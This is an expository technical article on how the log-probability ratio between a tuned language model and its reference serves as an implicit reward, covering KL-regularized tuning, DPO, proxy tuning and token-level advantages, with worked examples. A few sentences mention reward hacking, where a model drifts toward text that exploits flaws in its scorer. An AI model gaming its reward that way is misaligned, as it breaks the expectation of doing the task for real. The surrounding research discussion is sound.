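# Log-Probability Ratios Between Tuned and Reference Models as Implicit Reward Functions

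## Tuned models, reference models and the ratio between them

The log-ratio between a tuned language model and its reference model is the log-probability that the tuned model gives a text minus the log-probability that the reference model gives the same text. The reference model is the model before some round of training, and the tuned model is the same network afterwards. The log-ratio is positive if the training made the text more likely and negative if it made the text less likely.

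Researchers use this log ratio in two ways, both based on the same arithmetic. Some treat it as a reward because they think a model's probabilities rise most on the text that its training favoured most. Others compute it on a pair of small models and apply it to a much larger one, hoping to get the effect of tuning the larger model without the compute that would take.

### Logits and log-probabilities

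A language model works on tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up its fixed vocabulary. For a given prefix (the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far), its last layer outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A logit can be negative or larger than one, and the whole set adds up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

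$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_{u} e^{z(u)}}$$

Here $s$ is the prefix, $v$ a token, $z(v)$ its logit and $\pi$ the model. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, the response so far is "It is", and only three tokens could come next: "Paris", "the" and "Lyon". Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

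To write a response, the model samples a token, appends it to the prefix and repeats. The probability of the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models after their first pass over web text, starts its definitions from this factorization. Such products shrink fast: 500 tokens at a probability of one half each come to about $3 \times 10^{-151}$. Logarithms turn the product into a manageable sum:

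$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The logarithms here are natural, and $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. A log-probability is at most zero, and values closer to zero mean more likely text.

### Tuning, and the penalty for moving too far

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a model that continues text. In an example from Lambert, such a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Tuning is the further training that makes the model answer the question.

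Supervised tuning keeps the pretraining objective of raising the log-probability of the next token, but changes the data to prompts paired with good responses. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

Preference tuning starts from comparisons in which somebody picks the better of two responses to a prompt. The older method fits a reward model, a network that scores responses, to these choices and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate network and adjusts the language model's own probabilities so that the chosen responses gain on the rejected ones, relative to the reference model. In the DPO code in Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the "reward" of a response is a constant times the log-ratio, which is the response's log-probability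 under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference.

In reinforcement-learning tuning, the model samples its own responses, something scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model, so this category overlaps with the previous one, or from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Researchers call tuning with such a program reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

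A reward on its own would let the model drift a long way from its starting point, often toward text that exploits flaws in the scorer. The usual restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference model is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the tuned model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the tuned model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, which is 0.529 minus 0.161, or 0.368. It would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities. Swapping the two models gives 0.511, so KL divergence is not symmetric, unlike an ordinary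 distance.

With the penalty in place, tuning maximizes what the literature calls a KL-regularized objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the responses that the model writes, and the weight beta ($\beta$) scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose response A has a reward of 1 and response B has a reward of 0. Raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 then increases the average reward by 0.4. With $\beta = 1$ the penalty is 0.368, slightly less than the gain in reward, so the shift improves the objective. With $\beta = 2$ the penalty is 0.736, so the objective is higher if the probability stays at 0.5 than if it moves to 0.9.

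Not every reinforcement learning run includes this KL penalty. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) list a KL weight of zero for the runs that produced their small tuned models. They could still compute a log-ratio, since any two models with a shared vocabulary have one, but without the penalty it is less clear whether the ratio should be called a reward.

### The log-ratio of a short response

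For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ the log-ratio is

$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

and because each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so is their difference. The table works through the response "It is Paris" to the question about France, with invented probabilities. Its last row is the marker by which a model ends its response, which counts as a token like any other.

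| Token | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | 0.020 | 0.200 | 2.30 |
| "is" | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.47 |
| "Paris" | 0.665 | 0.488 | −0.31 |
| end of response | 0.050 | 0.900 | 2.89 |
| Whole response | 0.00033 | 0.070 | 5.35 |

Tuning made this response about 211 times as likely, a log-ratio of 5.35. Nearly all of the gain comes from the opening word and the token that ends the response, as one would expect from training that turned a model that continues text into one that answers questions. The token "Paris", which states the fact, has a negative log-ratio because the tuned model in this example continues with "the" (as in "the city of Paris") more often than the reference model does.

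The subtraction also removes whatever the reference model already favoured. If both models give a response the same probability, its log-ratio is zero, however likely the response is. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) value the log-ratio for this reason in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. A small model's behaviour after reinforcement learning reflects both what it gained from the training and the limits of its size. Comparing the model with the version from before the training leaves only what the training changed.

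The reference model determines which stages of training the ratio covers. Meta's Llama 2 chat models went through supervised tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a ratio against the pretrained model covers both stages.

The log-ratio can be read as a reward because of the KL-regularized objective. If the tuned model maximizes that objective exactly, its log-ratio equals the reward divided by beta, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The log-ratio times a positive constant is therefore called an implicit reward. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of transfer, calls this optimum "idealized", and real training runs stop short of it.

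### Logits in place of log-probabilities

Most software for this kind of work subtracts logits, without first converting them to probabilities. The shortcut is harmless, for a reason that the softmax formula makes plain. Taking its logarithm gives $\log \pi(v \mid s) = z(v) - \log \sum_u e^{z(u)}$, and the second term is the same for every token $v$. So at any one step

$$z_{\mathrm{tuned}}(v) - z_{\mathrm{ref}}(v) = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)} + c(s)$$

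where $c(s)$ depends on the prefix and not on the token. Here is the "Paris" step again, with the tuned model's logits filled in:

| Next token | Reference logit | Tuned logit | Logit difference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 2 | 4 | 2 | −0.31 |
| "the" | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.69 |
| "Lyon" | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.31 |

Each logit difference exceeds the log-ratio beside it by 2.31. This constant cancels in the softmax when the differences are added to another model's logits. However, the sign of a difference shows whether tuning raised or lowered a token's probability only after the constant is subtracted. All three logit differences here are positive, yet tuning lowered the probability of both "Paris" and "Lyon".

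### Adding a small pair's difference to a large model

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, introduce the recipe through an identity that nobody could dispute: a tuned model's logits equal the untuned model's logits plus the difference between the two. For a large model that no one has tuned, the difference is unknown. The recipe puts a small pair's difference in its place:

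$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(\cdot \mid s) = \mathrm{softmax}\left( z_{\mathrm{large}}(s) + \alpha \left[ z_{\mathrm{small,\,tuned}}(s) - z_{\mathrm{small,\,ref}}(s) \right] \right)$$

The strength $\alpha$ is often 1. In token-by-token addition, all three models receive the same prefix, the sum gives a distribution over the next token, one token is chosen from it, and the procedure repeats.

Suppose the large untuned model has logits of 5, 1 and 0 for "Paris", "the" and "Lyon", which puts 97.6% on "Paris". Adding the small pair's differences of 2, 3 and 1 gives 7, 4 and 1, or 95.0% on "Paris", 4.7% on "the" and 0.2% on "Lyon". The small tuned model gave "Paris" 49%. Tuning the small model multiplied the odds of "the" against "Paris" by 2.7, and adding the differences multiplies the large model's odds by the same factor, though the two models start from very different odds.

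Two groups applied this method to chat models at about the same time. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, justified it by interpreting the ratio as a reward. They illustrated it with a question about where Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small untuned model spread its probability over his birth year and two possible cities. The small tuned model dropped the year, since the question asked for a place, but did not single out the correct city. The large untuned model had the facts right but, like the small untuned model, did not keep to the question. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the small pair's ratio (the same operation as adding logits) made the correct city the most probable answer.

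In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the formula from DExperts, a 2021 method for steering text generation, and noted that its sum can also be grouped as the small tuned model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models. Grouped this way, the formula gives a small tuned model the benefit of more pretraining.

The ratio is attractive mostly because reinforcement learning on a large model takes so much computation. The model in training must write many responses before every update, and Feng and colleagues point out that larger models write each response more slowly. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RAST* that reinforcement learning also keeps several networks of the same size in memory: the model itself, its reference, and often a reward model and a critic that estimates future reward. By Lambert's account, the reinforcement-learning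 stage of Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs.

Adding a small pair's logits requires no training of the large model. Each token requires one pass through the large model and two through small ones, which Mitchell and colleagues note is little more computation than running the large model alone when the size gap is wide. Feng and colleagues, who trained a second model on the ratio instead of adding it during generation, reported about four hours of training on 8 GPUs. They compared this with another group's direct reinforcement learning on the same model, which took 32 GPUs for at least a week and reached a comparable score. The four hours exclude training the small tuned model, and the model trained on the ratio had 1.7 billion parameters, hardly more than the 1.5 billion of the models in the small pair.

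The recipe needs only output logits, so it is also useful when a company sells the use of a model but keeps its weights private. In practice it needs logits for the whole vocabulary, and the large model and the small pair must share that vocabulary. Hayase and colleagues avoided the second requirement by converting every model's predictions from tokens to bytes, which let them apply a pair from one family (OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters) to a larger model from another (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters).

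In an early experiment, Liu and colleagues used a pair of 7-billion-parameter models to close 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its officially tuned chat version, averaged over five measures. On arithmetic word problems, the method closed only about half of the gap.

Even if the small pair carried exactly the right reward, the addition could give a different result from tuning the large model, because the objective above rewards whole responses while the recipe rescales probabilities one token at a time. Mitchell and colleagues describe their step-by-step version as an approximation.

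It is also uncertain whether the implied reward stays the same as models get bigger. Ouyang and colleagues build their method on the hypothesis that the probability changes from reinforcement learning are "largely model-size invariant". Mitchell and colleagues found that a shift taken from a large tuned pair tended to make responses more helpful than the same kind of shift from a small pair, which is hard to reconcile with a single reward shared by models of all sizes.

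## From a KL-regularized objective to a reward, and what the ratio leaves undetermined

For any one prompt, the KL-regularized objective has an exact solution that fits on one line. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, writes out every step of the algebra. The reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the model's own responses, so the two terms merge:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

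Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ then puts everything under one logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one over all responses. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that and gives the optimum:

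$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective for a model $\pi$ equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but not on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. The maximum value, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is the soft value of the prompt.

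The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the multipliers are to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the formula as a generalized Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood.

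Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a prompt.

### A prompt with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0, and beta is 0.5.

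| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Reference × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Tuned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 3.776$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the tuned probabilities. The tuned model has an average reward of 0.767 and a penalty of 0.103, so its objective is 0.664, which equals $0.5 \ln 3.776$. The reference model itself would score 0.55. Always answering B would score only 0.398, because the penalty for never answering A or C outweighs the extra reward.

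Multiplying the log-ratios by $\beta$ gives −0.164, 0.336 and −0.664, and adding $\beta \log Z = 0.664$ recovers the rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0. Without that constant, the values have the right differences but not always the right signs. Response A has a positive reward but a negative log-ratio, because its reward is below the soft value of the prompt and tuning therefore made it less likely.

### Direct preference optimization

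In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since the sum runs over every text the model could write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a use for the inverted formula in which $Z(x)$ is not needed. Their starting point was the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in reward:

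$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so subtraction removes it. In the example, the probability that a person prefers B to A is $\sigma(1 - 0.5)$, or 0.62. The log-ratios give the same answer, because $0.5 \times (0.671 + 0.329)$ is also 0.5. DPO writes the probability in terms of the model in training and adjusts that model until the recorded choices become as likely as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

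$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly.

Some other losses that compare the two responses leave out the reference model. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, proved that if the preferences encode the change from reference to target, rather than the target itself, then the log-ratio is the only form inside the sigmoid, up to a constant, that recovers the target model. In a synthetic test that met this condition, DPO came closer to the target than four rival losses. Whether real preference data meet the condition has to be tested, and their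 results on instruction-following datasets suggested that these data do.

### What two checkpoints leave open

Anyone with the tuned model and its reference can compute the log-ratio exactly, yet three parts of the reward stay out of reach.

Beta is one of the things the ratio leaves undetermined. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and beta by the same positive number leaves the optimum unchanged. Rewards of 1, 2 and 0 with a beta of 1 would have produced the same tuned model as in the table. We can therefore set beta to 1 and call the log-ratio the reward, but its scale then depends on the strength of the penalty as much as on the scorer. If two teams use the same scorer and different betas, their checkpoints imply rewards of different sizes.

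The log-ratio also leaves the per-prompt constant undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that in each family of equivalent rewards, exactly one equals beta times a log-ratio, the one with $Z(x) = 1$. This affects comparisons across prompts. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) studies the case where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. Let beta be 0.5 again. If the reference model solves a hard problem 20% of the time, $Z$ is 2.28 and a correct answer has a log-ratio of 1.18. If it solves an easy problem 90% of the time, $Z$ is 6.75 and a correct answer has a log-ratio of only 0.09, though it earns the same reward. The constant can be estimated by sampling responses from the reference model and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$, but this requires already knowing the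 reward. The log-ratio can therefore rank responses to one prompt, but it is a poor guide to which of two prompts got the better response.

The third gap is the reward for text that the reference model never writes. If a response has a reference probability of zero, its optimal probability is also zero, whatever its reward. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the algebra still formally holds, but a response with a probability of $10^{-30}$ will never appear in training. Even a multiplier of $e^{20}$ would raise it only to about $5 \times 10^{-22}$. Such a text still has a log-ratio, but its value is a side effect of training on other text. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyzes a simplified case in which a token that never appears as a response in the preference data gets no gradient, so its parameters keep their initial values. An explicit reward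 model trained on the same data can still generalize to that token through its hidden representations.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, has general versions of these results. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes all the rewards compatible with a given optimal policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the reward is fixed only up to changes on outcomes of zero probability and "potential shaping", which shifts reward between the steps of a sequence. For text, shaping can move reward from one token to another, but it changes the total for a whole response by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

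All of this assumes that the model writes every token itself. An agent that calls tools or browses websites also receives text it did not write and could not fully predict. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that the soft values at intermediate steps do not cancel in this case, so the two models' probabilities alone do not give the exact reward.

### Every tuned model is optimal for its own log-ratio

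Mitchell and colleagues point out that the log-ratio can be read as a reward without the derivation's assumption that tuning maximized a KL-regularized objective. For any tuned model, we can define the reward as $\beta$ times its log-ratio. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is the tuned probability divided by the reference probability, and multiplying it by the reference probability gives back the tuned probability. The tuned probabilities sum to one, so $Z(x)$ is 1 and the tuned model is the optimum of the KL-regularized objective with this reward.

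This lets the method work on any pair of checkpoints, but it also means that the identity is not evidence of anything. A model tuned on shuffled sentences, or with a bug that flips every preference label, is still the exact optimum for the reward defined by its own log-ratio. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy is optimal under some reward function. AI Impacts, a research group, recounts the same observation from a debate over whether advanced AI systems would maximize expected utility. A creature twitching on the ground maximizes a utility function that returns 1 whenever the creature does what it in fact does. The implicit reward is built in much the same way, since it is high for whatever tuning made more likely.

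*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the redundancy precise. Language models and the rewards formed from their log-probabilities correspond one to one. If rewards come from that class and optimization is exact, then fitting a reward to preference data and running reinforcement learning on it produces the same model as fitting the language model to the data directly, so the reward adds no information. In practice, fitting a reward first often works better. The explanation best supported by the paper's experiments is that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one, so training can first learn a simple scorer and then search only among the models that are optimal for it.

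Interpreting the log-ratio as a reward is useful only if the reward also predicts something that did not go into computing it. It might rank responses that neither model saw in training the way the original scorer would, which experiments using the log-ratio as a scorer can test. Or it might predict how a different model changes under the same tuning. Suppose a larger model starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three responses in the example. If tuning amounts to applying a fixed reward, the formula for the optimum predicts the larger model's probabilities after tuning. If tuning instead pulls every model toward one fixed distribution over responses, the larger model should end up with the same probabilities as the small one.

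| Response | Larger reference | After tuning, same reward | After tuning, same target distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.088 | 0.360 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.718 | 0.587 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.194 | 0.053 |

The two forecasts differ enough for an experiment to distinguish them. Under a shared reward and beta, the larger pair's log-ratios would be −0.128, 0.872 and −1.128, each 0.20 above the small pair's. In general, a shared reward and beta require the two pairs' log-ratios to differ only by a constant for each prompt. In a related result, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that one policy does not determine the reward, but that policies for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determine it up to a constant.

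### Supervised tuning

Supervised tuning uses no scorer or preference pairs, so it is less obvious what reward its log-ratio could represent. By the identity above, such a reward always exists, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) relies on that identity to treat both supervised and DPO-tuned models as having learned a reward embedded in their datasets.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, try to derive the connection. They begin with imitation learning, where the goal is a model whose behaviour is as close as possible to the demonstrations, and add the KL penalty toward the reference. They use a standard rewriting to turn this into a search over reward functions, with the KL-regularized objective as the inner problem, and then substitute the inner problem's known solution. When closeness is measured by total variation, the result is $\beta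 \log \pi(y \mid x)$ on the demonstrations, which is the ordinary supervised loss up to a factor, plus terms they treat as constants.

The derivation assumes that the initial reward can be chosen so that the untrained model is already optimal for it, and the simplification for total variation is valid only while the rewards stay within a bounded range. Because the reference model's log-probability is now a constant with no gradient, nothing in the supervised loss holds the model near its reference. Wang and colleagues suggest using smaller learning rates to keep it close. With Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, supervised tuning at a lower rate followed by DPO raised the win rate on instruction-following benchmarks by up to 6 percentage points, from 15.6% to 21.5%. This is weak support for the theory, since smaller steps could help for reasons unrelated to rewards.

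SPIN runs preference tuning with the demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own sample as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that a version of SPIN with a linear loss has, on average, the same gradient as plain supervised tuning. The rejected samples add nothing to the average gradient because the model draws them in proportion to their probabilities, which must sum to one.

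If supervised tuning converges, the tuned model matches the distribution of the demonstrations, so the log-ratio measures how much more often the demonstrators write a response than the reference model does. The last column of the table above shows this case. For the small pair, the log-ratios are −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33, so B ranks first. For the larger model, tuned on the same demonstrations, they are 1.28, 0.67 and −2.43, and A ranks first because the larger reference model rarely wrote it. Supervised tuning can therefore imply different rewards at different model sizes even when it succeeds perfectly. Real runs are messier, but this is a reason to expect a ratio from reinforcement learning on a fixed scorer to transfer better between sizes than a ratio from demonstrations.

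### When training stops short, and when it runs too far

Training rarely reaches the optimum in practice. The objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, falls short of its maximum by beta times the KL divergence from the current model to the optimum, so it directly measures how close a run got. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) therefore uses it to compare training methods. Computing it requires the reward, which someone with only the two checkpoints does not have.

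Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. Across 22 runs in total, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. Those PPO models were therefore some way from the optimum for the reward they were trained on.

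Stopping training early shrinks the gaps in the implied reward and can change their relative sizes. If training in the three-response example had stopped with every probability halfway between its starting point and its optimum, the implied gap would be 0.27 between B and A and 0.15 between A and C, while both gaps are 0.5 in the true reward. Each checkpoint is the exact optimum for some reward, and that reward changes with every update.

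DPO can fail in the opposite direction. A typical preference dataset has one human choice per pair of responses, so every recorded preference is unanimous. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) shows that if no response appears in more than one pair and the model is flexible enough, the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap grows without limit. With beta at 0.1, a gap of 10 gives a loss of 0.31 and a gap of 50 gives 0.007. Beta slows the gap's growth but does not bound it.

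A model can minimize the loss while putting nearly all its probability on text outside the dataset, because it is enough for the rejected responses to have almost no probability and the preferred ones to have more. Lambert shows a DPO run of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin between preferred and rejected responses widened while the probability of the preferred ones drifted down. A preferred response can therefore have a negative log-ratio, and the size of the ratio may depend more on how long training ran than on how strongly anyone preferred the response.

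Fisch and colleagues' remedy is to train an explicit reward model first and then fit the language model so that its implicit reward matches the explicit one. For each pair of responses, the loss is the squared difference between the implicit reward gap and the explicit reward gap, so $Z(x)$ cancels here too. They prove that, given enough variety in the pairs, the model that minimizes this loss is the KL-regularized optimum for the explicit reward. Because the target gaps are finite, the loss no longer pushes the implicit reward gaps toward infinity.

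They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using a small PaLM 2 model and judging the results with a separate "oracle" reward model. Each training set had 30,000 preference pairs, and the share in which the longer summary was preferred ranged from 20% to 80% across sets. When that share was 50% or less, contrary to the oracle's preference for longer summaries, all the distilled models beat DPO. On a dialogue dataset without an artificial bias, the best distilled model won 65.8% of comparisons against the supervised starting point, slightly more than DPO's 64.2%.

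Distillation also allows the scorer and the model that learns from it to differ in size. In DPO, the implicit reward is computed from the tuned model itself, so the scorer has to be as large as that model. An explicit reward model can be larger or smaller than the language model it trains.

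## What the ratio means at a single token

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Token-by-token addition uses these one at a time, so it depends on what a single token's log-ratio measures. This is not simply the token's reward. For example, a program that checks a mathematics answer gives no reward until the answer is complete, but tuning against that program changes token probabilities throughout the response.

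### Text generation as a decision process

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prefix $s$, and the action is the next token $v$. The transition is deterministic, because appending $v$ to $s$ always gives the same longer prefix $s'$. The process stops when the model writes the marker that ends its response, and in the usual setup the scorer gives the whole reward at that point. Because prefixes only grow, they form a tree, with the prompt at the root and the finished responses at the ends of the branches.

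The soft value of an unfinished prefix is beta times the log of the average exponentiated reward when the reference model writes the rest:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\left[ e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \right]$$

At the prompt, the soft value is $\beta \log Z(x)$. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that for very large $\beta$, this value approaches the average reward of the reference model's continuations. As $\beta$ goes to zero, it approaches the highest reward among them.

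The soft action value $Q(s,v)$ is what a particular next token leads to. If the response continues after $v$, then $Q(s,v)$ equals $V(s')$. If $v$ is the end marker, $Q(s,v)$ is the reward $r(x,y)$. The soft value of a prefix then follows from the action values of its possible next tokens, a relation known as the soft Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{v} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,v)/\beta}$$

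These definitions give the optimal model's probability for any single token. Take all the responses that begin with the prefix $s$ and add up their optimal probabilities. Each of them is the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$, so the sum is the reference model's probability of writing $s$, times $e^{V(s)/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$. The same sum for the longer prefix $s'$ has $e^{Q(s,v)/\beta}$ in place of $e^{V(s)/\beta}$ and an extra factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)$. Dividing the second sum by the first cancels everything else:

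$$\pi^*(v \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,v) - V(s))/\beta}$$

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) gives this proof in full and states the result in logits: the optimal model's logits are the reference model's logits plus $Q(s,v)/\beta$. Taking logarithms gives the meaning of a token's log-ratio:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)} = Q(s,v) - V(s)$$

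Reinforcement-learning researchers call the right-hand side an advantage. It measures how much better the prospects are after this token than they were before it.

### One response, token by token

Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount and a model has to find the original price. The answer is $50, but a weak model often adds 20% to $40 and gets $48. Assume that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, that beta is 0.5, and that the reference model solves the problem 20% of the time. The table follows the response "40 / 0.8 = 50", using invented success rates.

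| Token | Chance that the reference model finishes correctly from here | Action value | Advantage | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0.20 | soft value 0.412 | | |
| "40" | 0.20 | 0.412 | 0 | 0 |
| "/" | 0.80 | 0.905 | 0.493 | 0.987 |
| "0.8" | 0.95 | 0.978 | 0.073 | 0.146 |
| "=" | 0.95 | 0.978 | 0 | 0 |
| "50" | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| end of response | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
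| Whole response | | | 0.588 | 1.177 |

The scorer gives its reward at the end marker, where the log-ratio is zero because success was already certain. The division sign receives no reward directly but has most of the log-ratio, because it raises the reference model's chance of success from 20% to 80%. Tuning to the optimum raises the probability of that sign from 0.20 to 0.54.

Log-ratios rank the possible next tokens after a given prefix by action value and preserve the spacing between those values, but they are not comparable across prefixes. For example, the equals sign after one prefix has a log-ratio of 0 and an action value of 0.978, while the division sign after another has a higher log-ratio, 0.987, but a lower action value, 0.905.

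### Adding up the tokens

Each action value in the table is also the soft value of the next prefix, so when we add up the advantages, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

$$\beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(x,y) - V(x)$$

This sum telescopes to the earlier result for whole responses, which here gives $1 - 0.412 = 0.588$. The advantages over any stretch in the middle of a response also add up to the change in soft value from the start of the stretch to its end.

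The older name for this is path consistency. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) proved it in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* for a different regularizer, an entropy bonus that rewards a policy for spreading out its probability. Their result holds for any sequence of actions, regardless of what produced it. They also proved the converse, that if a policy and a value function satisfy the one-step equation at every state and action, both are optimal. Their algorithm trains by penalizing violations of the equation, so it can learn from recorded behaviour as well as fresh samples. A follow-up, *Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017), added a KL penalty toward an earlier copy of the policy. Without the entropy bonus or discounting of later rewards, the Trust-PCL equation becomes the one used here.

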